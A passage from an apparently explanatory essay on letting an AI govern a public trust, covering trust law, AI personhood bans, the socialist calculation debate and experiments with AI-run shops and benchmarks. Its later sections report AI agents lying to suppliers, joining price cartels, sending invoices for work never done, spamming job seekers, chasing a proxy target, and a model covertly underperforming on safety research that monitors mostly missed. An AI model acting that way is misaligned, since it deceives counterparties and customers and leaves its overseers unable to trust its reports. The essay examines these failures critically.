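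In countries with English-style law, a purpose trust is usually not a legal person, so the trustee owns the assets and signs the contracts. To have an AI run the trust, the founder would have to appoint as trustee a legal person that software controls, such as one of Bayern's LLCs. Trust law accepts companies as trustees, so this isn't obviously impossible. But US states generally restrict the business of acting as a trustee to licensed banks and trust companies, and a licensing authority would want to know who was running the applicant.

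A much simpler option would be to keep the human trustees and write into the trust's deed that they must follow the AI's decisions, which would give the AI most of the power. This is Solum's middle stage, and it needs neither a loophole nor an ownerless company.

The courts could still intervene. In the case of the Russian bonds, a court would order the trustee to ignore the deed, because events the founder had not foreseen would make obeying it defeat the trust's purpose. The region's trustees could ask for the same relief if the AI wanted to sell the power utility at the bottom of a market crash. But they would have to notice the problem in time and choose to go to court, and trustees who had spent years signing whatever the AI prepared might do neither.

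Courts can also remove a trustee who breaches the duty of care and appoint another. An AI-controlled company serving as trustee would not be exempt, and Bayern accepts that governments can regulate, sue or dissolve an ownerless LLC like any other LLC. A public trust is easier to challenge than the robot's house because a public official can usually bring a case, though rarely over a decision that is only unwise.

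A state holding fund is the simplest case because the legislature that created it can change who may govern it. Kazakhstan's parliament, for example, could end the argument over SKAI by amending the fund's law to admit or exclude an AI.

### Chesterman's case against personhood

A legislature could make all these devices unnecessary by declaring AI systems to be legal persons. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could do this, but that nobody has given a good enough reason to do so. Some countries have given legal personality to temples and rivers, so a legal person need not be human or consist of humans.

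Some people favour legal personhood for AI because it would be useful, and others because they think a sufficiently humanlike AI would deserve it. Chesterman complains that advocates often slide from one argument to the other. People think of rights when they see a robot with a face and a name, but not when the same software runs in a data centre.

The main practical argument for making an AI a legal person, as with Milei's companies, is that victims need somebody to sue. Chesterman thinks the gaps in existing law are smaller than advocates suppose. Making the AI liable would also shift liability away from the people and companies that bear it now, and give them a reason to pass their riskiest activities to the AI. Limited companies already let owners avoid liability in a similar way, but the law tolerates this because it encourages investment, and courts can sometimes hold owners liable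 if they abuse the company form.

Contracts don't require AI personhood either, since trading algorithms already make binding deals on behalf of their owners, and criminal law doesn't require it. A fine would influence an AI only if it were programmed to take money into account, and a government can recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without treating the product as a person. There is also no obvious line between software that would qualify for personhood and software that wouldn't. Chesterman would keep responsibility with users, owners and manufacturers, but accepts that his view on personhood might change if a machine one day had moral worth comparable to a human's.

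The case against legal personhood is particularly strong for a public trust. The steelworkers could already sue the trust or its trustee, so making the AI a legal person would mainly give the people who chose it somebody else to blame. But Chesterman's argument does not rule out letting an AI make the trust's decisions while people remain liable for them.

### Laws against AI personhood

Politicians have mostly moved toward Chesterman's view. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Hundreds of experts objected in an open letter. By April 2020, a draft parliamentary report on intellectual property opposed giving AI legal personality of any kind.

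Some US states have gone further and passed laws against AI personhood. In 2022, Idaho denied personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants or bodies of water. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, proposed to deny AI personhood and bar it from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

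A ban on AI personhood alone would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the software acts through an LLC, which states already recognise, and does not need to be a legal person itself. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers targets the method more directly, but a founder might argue that software named in an operating agreement is not a "manager", or form the company in another state.

Argentina's bill, by contrast, would recognise companies that software operates, and Bayern notes that Vermont already allows an LLC to provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. A legislature that wanted people to govern public trusts could explicitly require a majority of human trustees, forbid any deed that binds them to follow software, and make them record their own reasons for large decisions such as closing the furnace. The last rule would be the hardest to enforce,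 because the trustees could ask the AI to write their reasons.

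## Whether a computer could plan production across many firms

An AI that had lawfully become a trustee would still need to work out whether closing the furnace was a good idea. That depends partly on what the steelworks' power, ore and workers could produce elsewhere, which prices roughly indicate in a market economy. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner who owned all of industry could manage without such prices. The answer affects how much industry one AI could sensibly run.

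### Mises's railway

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Mises imagined a state that owned every mine, factory and machine. People could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have prices. But nobody would buy or sell locomotives, because the state would own them all, and Mises argued that goods can't have a meaningful price if they are never traded.

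Suppose the state is considering a new railway. The line would reduce the resources needed to transport some goods, but building it would take iron, coal, machines and labour. A planner needs a common unit to add up the tonnes of material and hours of work and compare the total with the savings. In a market economy that unit is money. Mises thought that without it the state could still order the railway to be built, but would have to base the decision on vague estimates.

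Mises argued that even intelligent planners who knew exactly which goods people needed most might not know the cheapest way to make them. He accepted that an economy in which nothing changed could carry on with its old methods. He also accepted that prices leave things out. Somebody calculating the profit from a waterworks, for example, would count the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled only through lost tourism.

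Mises rejected the idea that state-owned industries could solve this problem by trading with each other. He argued that when a coal syndicate supplies an iron syndicate, a real price can form only if each owns the assets it uses.

### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought this last step was wrong. Breit and Lange (1934), in *The Way to the Socialist Planned Economy*, had already proposed an economy of self-managed workers' cooperatives that anyone could join. Each industry would be a monopoly called a "public trust", according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. Two years later Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered Mises by arguing that a price can be any number from which a manager can learn what must be given up to get something, even if the number doesn't come from a sale.

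In Lange's scheme, a central board announces a price for every input. Managers must treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993, *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*). The board then raises the price of coal if managers ask for more than there is, and lowers it if coal piles up. After enough rounds, supply should match demand.

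The other Austrian in the debate, Friedrich Hayek, asked why anyone would imitate competition when they could simply have it. He also thought the scheme would need a great many officials to check the managers' calculations. Mises added that the important decisions in a market economy are about moving money from one industry to another, and that people make them carefully because their own fortunes are at risk. Cottrell and Cockshott, who support planning, reject this last claim. They think experts whose reputations depended on their results could make such decisions well.

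They do see a different problem in Lange's scheme, which arises before prices settle. If three plants request more power than is available, a market gives it to the highest bidder, but the board has no obvious rule for deciding who goes without, and a plant that runs short soon leaves its customers short too. Lange's views also shifted, and by 1943 he wanted farms, shops and many small and medium-sized firms to stay private because he thought only private initiative could supply the necessary flexibility.

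### A plan with two products

To illustrate the dispute, suppose the region's steelworks makes beams and pipes with a fixed supply of power and labour. Values are in thousands of dollars.

| | One batch of beams | One batch of pipes | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (units) | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Labour (units) | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Value | 30 | 20 | |

If the works makes x batches of beams and y batches of pipes, the task is to maximize 30x + 20y while keeping 2x + y at or below 100 and x + y at or below 80.

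Making only beams uses up the power after 50 batches and earns 1,500. Making only pipes uses up the labour after 80 batches and earns 1,600. The best plan makes 20 batches of beams and 60 of pipes (x = 20, y = 60), which uses up both the power and the labour and earns 1,800. A computer can find this plan instantly, and standard methods can handle far larger versions of the problem.

The computer also calculates what one more unit of each input is worth. With 101 units of power, the best plan changes to 21 batches of beams and 59 of pipes, which earns 1,810, so the extra unit of power is worth 10. With 81 units of labour instead of 80, the best plan is 19 and 62, which also earns 1,810, so the extra unit of labour is worth 10 too. Economists call these figures shadow prices. They are the kind of prices that Mises thought required a market, but the computer calculated them without anyone buying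 or selling power or labour.

Lange's board could find the same prices by trial and error. If it set power at 5 and labour at 10, a batch of beams would cost 20 to make and a batch of pipes 15. Both would be profitable, managers would want to make more of each, and power and labour would run short. If it set power at 12, both products would lose money and the works would stand idle. At 10 and 10, beams cost exactly 30 and pipes exactly 20. The board would still have to tell the works how much to make, because a manager who breaks even at any level of output has no reason to choose 20 batches of beams over 25. (In industries where costs rise with output, the prices would settle the quantities too.)

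To produce this plan, the computer must be given eight numbers: two values, four input requirements and two limits. It must also be told that beams and pipes are the only options. If a batch of beams really takes 3 units of power, but a manager has reported 2 to make the product look good, the computer's plan will need 120 units of power when only 100 are available. With the correct figure, the best plan is 10 batches of beams and 70 of pipes, worth 1,700. More computation would not reveal the mistake before the steelworks ran short of power.

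### Hayek on who knows the numbers

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic. He wrote that a single mind in charge of a small economy would have to attach a number to each scarce resource, much like the shadow prices above. But he objected that nobody ever has all the facts, because they are scattered among millions of people and keep changing.

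Hayek meant knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle or a ship is about to leave half empty. Statistics can't pass this on to a central office because they lump different things together. For example, the figure of 2 units of power per batch might be an average that doesn't show that a mill overheats on hot afternoons, though every foreman knows it does.

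Prices let people act on such facts without collecting them in one place. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for tin, and the price rises. Thousands of firms use less tin or switch to a substitute without knowing why the price rose, and the makers of the substitute adjust in turn. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reads Hayek's point as a claim about what any single mind can know, as well as a complaint that planning is inefficient.

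Part of Hayek's argument is weaker now than in 1945. A central office no longer has to rely on monthly averages, because an AI could read every maintenance log, every message from the foremen and minute-by-minute readings from the mill. It would probably find out about the hot afternoons. But the foreman may never have written down what he knows, or may exaggerate the problem to get a new mill. Some of the knowledge also doesn't exist yet. Nobody can know whether builders would pay 25 for a batch of coated pipes until the works offers them some.

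In 1985 the economist Don Lavoie argued that the main difficulty in planning is writing down the equations, rather than solving them. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that people other than private entrepreneurs can run experiments. A planned economy could set aside a budget for new products and split it between at least two agencies, so that an inventor whom one turned down could try another. This is a reasonable reply, but the planners would need the discipline to close failed experiments and the older plants that successful ones made obsolete.

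### From 30,000 years to 17 minutes

In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that his answer to his critics would now be to put the equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He had come to regard the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He wrote that it was slow and overshot, and that each price change made some people richer and others poorer.

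Lange still did not want to abolish the market, because some economies might be too complicated for any computer and forecasts of consumer purchases had to be checked against actual purchases. He thought computers were most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because the investment will change them. Planners could choose a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, list the constraints, and calculate future shadow prices.

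Soviet experience made this look optimistic. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalls in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay a quip by the economist Nikolai Fedorenko that, with the help of computers, a fully checked and balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years.

Cottrell and Cockshott tried to show that the task was much smaller than that. A plan is hard to balance because products go into making each other. Suppose each unit of steel takes half a unit of power, each unit of power takes a fifth of a unit of steel to maintain the plant, and the region wants 90 units of steel for its own use. Making 90 units of steel takes 45 units of power, which takes another 9 units of steel, which takes another 4.5 units of power, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at 100 units of steel and 50 of power. In general,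 if q is the list of total outputs, d is what final users want, and A is the table of inputs needed per unit of output, the planner has to solve q = Aq + d.

An economy like the Soviet Union's had around 10 million distinct products, so the table would have 100 trillion entries. Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a supercomputer from the mid-1980s would need:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole table directly | About 1.5 million years |
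| Approach the answer in 20 rounds, as in the steel example | About 3 years |
| Do the same but skip the empty entries | About 17 minutes |

The last step works because most products need few direct inputs. Making pipes, for example, takes steel and power but not shampoo. If products average 100 inputs each, almost all of the table is blank. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in about a second, so Lange was right about this calculation.

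But balancing a plan is easier than finding the best one. The table allows for only one way of making each product. A planner who could make steel in two kinds of furnace would also have to choose between them, which requires a measure of cost. Cottrell and Cockshott use hours of labour, including the hours that went into the inputs. If a coat contains ten hours of labour and shoppers pay the equivalent of twelve for it, the planners make more coats. Mises had objected to labour time because two goods can take the same number of hours while one uses up more of a scarce material. Cottrell and Cockshott think planners can adjust for that.

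They also left data collection to another work, where they proposed a national network of cheap personal computers and a universal system of product codes. Such a network could deliver the numbers quickly, but it could not stop a manager from entering a wrong number, such as 2 instead of 3.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried to manage part of its economy with the help of a computer between 1971 and 1973. President Salvador Allende's government was nationalising companies faster than it could find people to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to management. Beer arrived in November, and the two built a team for what became Project Cybersyn.

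A telex network, which carried typed messages between machines, connected factories with Santiago. Each plant was to send a few figures each day, such as its use of raw materials and the number of workers absent. A program called Cyberstride compared these with the plant's recent history to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. If it detected a problem, it sent a warning to the plant first. The warning went to the officials above only if the plant failed to solve the problem within an agreed time.

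Beer intended this delay to protect the plants' independence, and it also fits Hayek's view that the people on the spot should act first. The team was also building a simulator, CHECO, on which officials could try out economic policies. The officials were to meet in an operations room with screens on the walls and seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests.

The network's most important test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telexes to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks it could still use. According to a widely repeated account, it kept food coming into Santiago with about 200 trucks. The network helped the government hold out, but it did not end the strike by itself. The strike ended in November, after Allende had brought military officers into the cabinet.

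During the strike, the project succeeded in helping people communicate quickly. Officials read the messages and decided where to send the trucks, and no program calculated a best plan. Of the more ambitious parts, the operations room reached only the prototype stage, and designers made the slides for its screens by hand. CHECO never guided policy. Cyberstride covered only some of the nationalised companies, and their figures often arrived late. After the coup of 11 September 1973, the military government abandoned the project.

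Cybersyn can't settle whether a computer could plan an economy, because nobody used it to set prices or calculate output for the country. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, instead considers it important because it combined dispersed data collection and selective warnings with human decisions. The historian Eden Medina, whose work informs that assessment, also emphasises the project's political, organisational and material limits, and a better computer would not have removed the political ones.

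### A planner that wins in simulation

Governments are unlikely to let researchers experiment on a real economy, but researchers can use a simulated one. Fernández Salguero examines a program that creates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, and runs each one under a central planner and under a market. The program scores the results on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and corruption, with lower scores being better. Across ten economies, the planner averaged 0.10, the market 0.31, and a version of the market with stronger trading between sectors 0.27. When a shock disrupted fuel supplies, about 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78% under the market.

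Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning is better, because the program favours the planner in several ways. The planner has data on which products go into which others, while the market's firms lack this data and don't have to buy any inputs. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, some sectors had to be empty, and in one typical economy about 41% had no firm, so the market could hardly have supplied what they made. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Innovation appears only as a penalty, so neither side can discover a new product.

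The part of the test on lying is more relevant to an AI trustee. Firms that exaggerated their needs did worse than honest ones because the program fined them. This shows that a big enough fine deters one kind of exaggeration when an audit catches it. The test doesn't cover firms that lie together or tell lies the auditor isn't checking for.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) makes Mises's question precise: given an economy and a policy goal, does any allocation of resources achieve the goal? It assumes human planners with human limits, and explicitly excludes an all-knowing being such as a deity. An AI falls between the two, because it can do calculations that no human could but still has to learn about the overheating mill from a sensor or a foreman.

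### One trust among many firms

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to the region's trust as it stands. Mises himself wrote that state and municipal companies could keep proper accounts because they were an "oasis" in an economy that still had private owners and markets. The trust can likewise look up what ore costs, what other mills charge for pipes, and what a used crane would sell for. It also doesn't have to plan its companies' output, since their managers do that.

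Outside prices can even improve the plan. Suppose neighbouring firms would pay 12 for a unit of power. The AI would not need to know why they wanted it. A batch of beams earns 10 more than a batch of pipes but uses one more unit of power, which the trust could sell for 12, so the steelworks should stop making beams. It would make 80 batches of pipes, and the trust would sell the remaining 20 units of power, raising the total from 1,800 to 1,840.

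That only works while the trust is too small to affect the price. If the trust's utility were the main supplier in the region, selling another 20 units might push the price down to 9. The plan would then earn 1,780, which is less than the trust could have made by selling no power. The AI would need to know much more about buyers, because it would have to predict how each of them would react to its decisions. It could also raise the price by holding power back, which would look like success in the trust's accounts while the region's residents paid more for electricity.

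As a trust buys up its suppliers and customers, it also loses outside prices. If it owned the mine, the railway and the steelworks, it could charge the steelworks anything for ore, and the accounts of all three companies would partly reflect that choice. Mises described the same problem on a larger scale in his example of coal and iron syndicates. The trust could still use world prices to value ore and steel, but there is no world price for an hour in a local rail yard. It could use shadow prices instead, but their accuracy would depend on the figures its managers supplied.

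No particular share of the economy marks the point at which this becomes serious. Samruk-Kazyna's group makes up a sizeable part of Kazakhstan's economy, but it sells oil and uranium abroad at prices it can compare with those of other producers. A much smaller trust that owned a region's only port would have no such comparison for the cost of a berth. The danger is greater where a group's companies deal mainly with each other, and Tokayev's complaint about the fund's noncompetitive purchases suggests that at least part of the Kazakh group has this problem.

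As the trust grew, it would also have fewer outside companies to learn from. Mises thought that public companies adopted better methods mainly because they saw them work at private ones, or because private suppliers pressed them to buy improved equipment. He was too harsh if he meant that public bodies never innovate, but a steelworks with no rivals finds it harder to tell whether its costs are high. Cottrell and Cockshott's competing innovation budgets might help, as long as the same AI did not control them all.

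Something similar could happen even if every trust stayed small. If hundreds of trusts used the same AI, they would still have different local information but might interpret it in the same way. The prices at which they traded would then reflect fewer independent opinions than there were buyers and sellers. A trust's deed could require its companies to invite outside bids for major inputs, even when another company in the trust could supply them. That would give the AI a price it had not set itself, as long as some bidders used a different AI or none.

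## How well present AI systems manage organisations

Even with good prices, an AI trustee would manage badly if it forgot its own decisions or believed whatever a salesman told it. Since 2025 researchers have tested for these weaknesses by giving AI agents small businesses to run, some real and some simulated. Nearly all the work is day-to-day management, which a trust leaves to its companies, but the tests still show how AI agents behave when they control money for weeks or months and decide for themselves what to do next.

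### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early test in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared later that year, when newer versions of Claude ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Better tools and procedures helped. Anthropic's staff made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so its prices rose and its promises became more realistic. But people still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and resolved the AI's problems with customers.

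Some of that trouble would have been serious in a larger organisation. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It was also ready to fix the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had won the chief executive's job. A region's residents could not rely on a trustee so easily misled about a vote.

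The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, had the job most like a trustee's, because it approved or refused requests from another agent, Claudius. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash's readiness to approve requests resembles SKAI's voting record.

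Claudius did worse among people who were trying to exploit it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test it in their newsroom, where it started with $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The journalists were doing this for fun, but people would have much stronger reasons to exploit a trust that owns a port and a steelworks.

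### A shop and a café with human staff

By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines in company offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs then set up a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people. It needed help with the lease and permits, and failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports.

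The shop run by the AI agent Luna had $100,000 in its account when the project started in March and $61,186 five months later, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and fees for using Claude came to about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Andon Labs employs and pays the staff itself, so the shop's balance may not reflect its full costs.

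*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that Luna had dismissed an employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Luna made the decision much less independently than the headlines suggested. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to look for the policy, and Luna then recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that people had already spoken to the worker several times, and asked whether the shop was really the right place for him. Luna recommended dismissal only after this exchange, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Profile reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson admitted the question was leading.

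The managers of the region's steelworks could ask leading questions too. If they told an AI trustee that they had tried everything to save the furnace, and asked whether it really had a future, the AI might recommend closure without finding any evidence of its own.

Luna was otherwise lenient. In July an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The staff liked this, but Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests, so a future AI manager may be less forgiving.

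In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café. Early reports were very positive, including PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published two weeks after the opening. According to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026), by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

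Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona, the AI managing a café, stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were being thrown away during the summer. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball, and people who came in for lunch walked out. Mona had eliminated waste, but this was a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what is wanted.

Such a mistake becomes obvious within weeks at a café, because hungry customers leave, but it can take much longer to show at a steelworks. An AI that cut the maintenance budget would report higher profits at first, and the region might not discover the problem until equipment began to fail years later.

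### Businesses started from scratch

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes how researchers gave seven AI models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to think of a business, find customers and make as much money as possible. The models earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much email that one recipient complained publicly. Most of the models were idle most of the time, and one chose to pause for more than 40 hours.

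The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All fifteen lost money, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Advertised little and turned customers away |
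| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Spent more on advertising than it earned back |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Promised things it did not yet have |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. The businesses were supposed to operate without human help, but Astra asked for it 21 times. Fable found real customers, including two who bought printed funeral programmes, but that business still lost $503.

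Astra came first despite losing money, so a model that did nothing would have beaten it. Ranking by profit over three days rewards caution, which could be a virtue in a trustee but would be a fault if a furnace needed a repair that took ten years to pay for itself.

Businesses that ran for longer had different problems. Andon Labs gave each of four models a radio station and $20, and in about five months the stations had earned only a few hundred dollars, according to Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio*. Claude's station came to focus heavily on trade unions and working hours, and Claude once told listeners that the programme did not need to continue. The founder of a trust might want an AI to raise such doubts with someone, but not to change the trust's work because of them.

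### A simulated year of vending

AI agents do better in simulations, which also make models easier to compare. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI gets $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so the AI has to keep track of what it agreed months earlier. In a separate version, several models compete at the same location.

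A new round in September 2026 compared three new models with earlier ones. The results below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in every competitive game |
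| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

All five multiplied their money many times over, and progress has been fast, as Grok 4.3 had ended its year with $35. But Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best result. The scores also exclude the fees for using the AI. A simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol, which earns nearly as much.

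A newer model is not always a better manager. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although Opus 5's results vary so much between runs that the difference could be chance. A trust that automatically installed each new version might replace a good trustee with a worse one.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. A trust might profit from such tactics for a while, but its companies deal with the same suppliers for decades, and some of those suppliers employ the region's residents.

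The instructions explain some of this behaviour, because they make the final bank balance the only thing that counts, while a trust would give its AI other duties as well. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also cautions that a simulation can't prove that a model would act the same way in a live business. But the instructions don't tell the AI to lie, and Astra earned the most without lying.

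Some models may still earn less when they behave better. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and no longer used several other deceptive practices, but it also earned less. It is hard to know whether the honesty caused the lower earnings, because the versions also differed in other ways, including how much they reasoned before acting.

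### Longer and more varied work

Running a vending machine is a long but repetitive task. AI companies have published figures on their own work, which is more varied. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, which resembles monitoring an industrial plant, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

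Google DeepMind's figures for the same month show that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

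An AI that is moderately reliable on each task can be unreliable on a whole decision. Suppose that deciding about the furnace involves five tasks, such as checking the repair estimate and forecasting the port's traffic. If an AI gets each one right 79% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all five right only 31% of the time. Human trustees' errors compound in the same way, but colleagues and staff catch some of them. An AI deciding alone would need a similar check on its work.

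These figures will soon be out of date. OpenAI's rate doubled in seven months, and a trust that takes two years to amend its deed would appoint a very different AI from the one it first tested.

### Honesty when nobody is checking

Trustees work with little supervision, so their honesty matters at least as much as their skill. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The best model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred, and the worst in more than half. Rates could differ widely even between models from the same company, so a supplier's reputation is a poor guide to a particular model's honesty.

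Even a low rate of cheating matters over many decisions. An AI that cheated 0.8% of the time, the best model's rate, would have an almost even chance of cheating at least once in 79 decisions, a year's work for Samruk-Kazyna's board. The true risk could be much smaller, because an ordinary board paper probably offers less temptation than a test designed to detect cheating.

Good conduct in one kind of work doesn't guarantee good conduct in another. GPT-6 Astra never lied to a vending supplier, but OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that the same model underperformed on some safety research without saying so. The underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company did not find the exact cause.

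This is worrying for a trust because a bad analysis can look like an honest one. Suppose the trustees ask an AI to prepare the case for repairing the furnace, and the AI has doubts about burning coal. If it quietly did a poor job, the trustees would see a weak case for the repair and conclude that they should close the furnace. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the research tasks. The same applies to the trust, because trustees who know about an objection can answer it or give the work to somebody else.

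Some models object openly. In the Make Me a Million test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented birth date on a sign-up form, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter one because it would be a false statement about identity. This refusal gave people a chance to solve the problem honestly.

### Comparisons with human managers

Few of these experiments included people doing the same job. Somebody with $1,000 and 77 hours to start a business might well have lost money too, and plenty of human-run cafés never make a profit. Faisal puts the share of people who buy something after clicking on an advertisement at 1.7% for Fable's businesses and about 4% for typical businesses run by humans. The comparison is rough because established firms have had much longer to improve their websites. Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the late employee much sooner. That would have been better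 for the shop, but not obviously for the worker.

In 2024, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues compared AI with human executives in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*. They had 344 people, including students and senior staff of a South Asian bank, play a game in which they ran a car company. OpenAI's GPT-4o also played, and beat the best humans on most measures, including profit. But the game's virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the best students, because the AI coped badly with sudden shocks such as the fall in demand during Covid-19.

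GPT-4o is far behind current models, which might handle a shock better. The pattern is still a reason not to judge an AI by its average performance alone. If an AI earned 10% more than human directors in nineteen years out of twenty and bankrupted the utility in the twentieth, the region would be worse off, and a short trial would probably miss the risk. The game also tested the job of a chief executive, so a fair comparison with a governing body would need a group of people who read the same papers, argue and vote, since a good board can correct the mistakes of its weaker members.

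### Conditions missing from the tests

The longest of these tests with real money lasted months, while a trust might need a furnace repair to last twenty years. A year of vending includes late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, but an AI can correct a bad purchase the following week, whereas a trust that builds the wrong power station can't fix its mistake that quickly.

Most of the people in the tests also had little power over the AI. Luna's two employees could complain or resign, but they couldn't close the port. No minister asked for a favour before an election. The Wall Street Journal's reporters put Claudius under real pressure, but they wanted free goods and an entertaining story. A union facing 500 job losses would be better organised, and its objections might be justified.

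Rare disasters are missing from these tests simply because the tests are too short. If a serious flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, a one-year test will miss it 99 times out of 100, and even a twenty-year test has only about an 18% chance of including one.

### A trial for the region's trust

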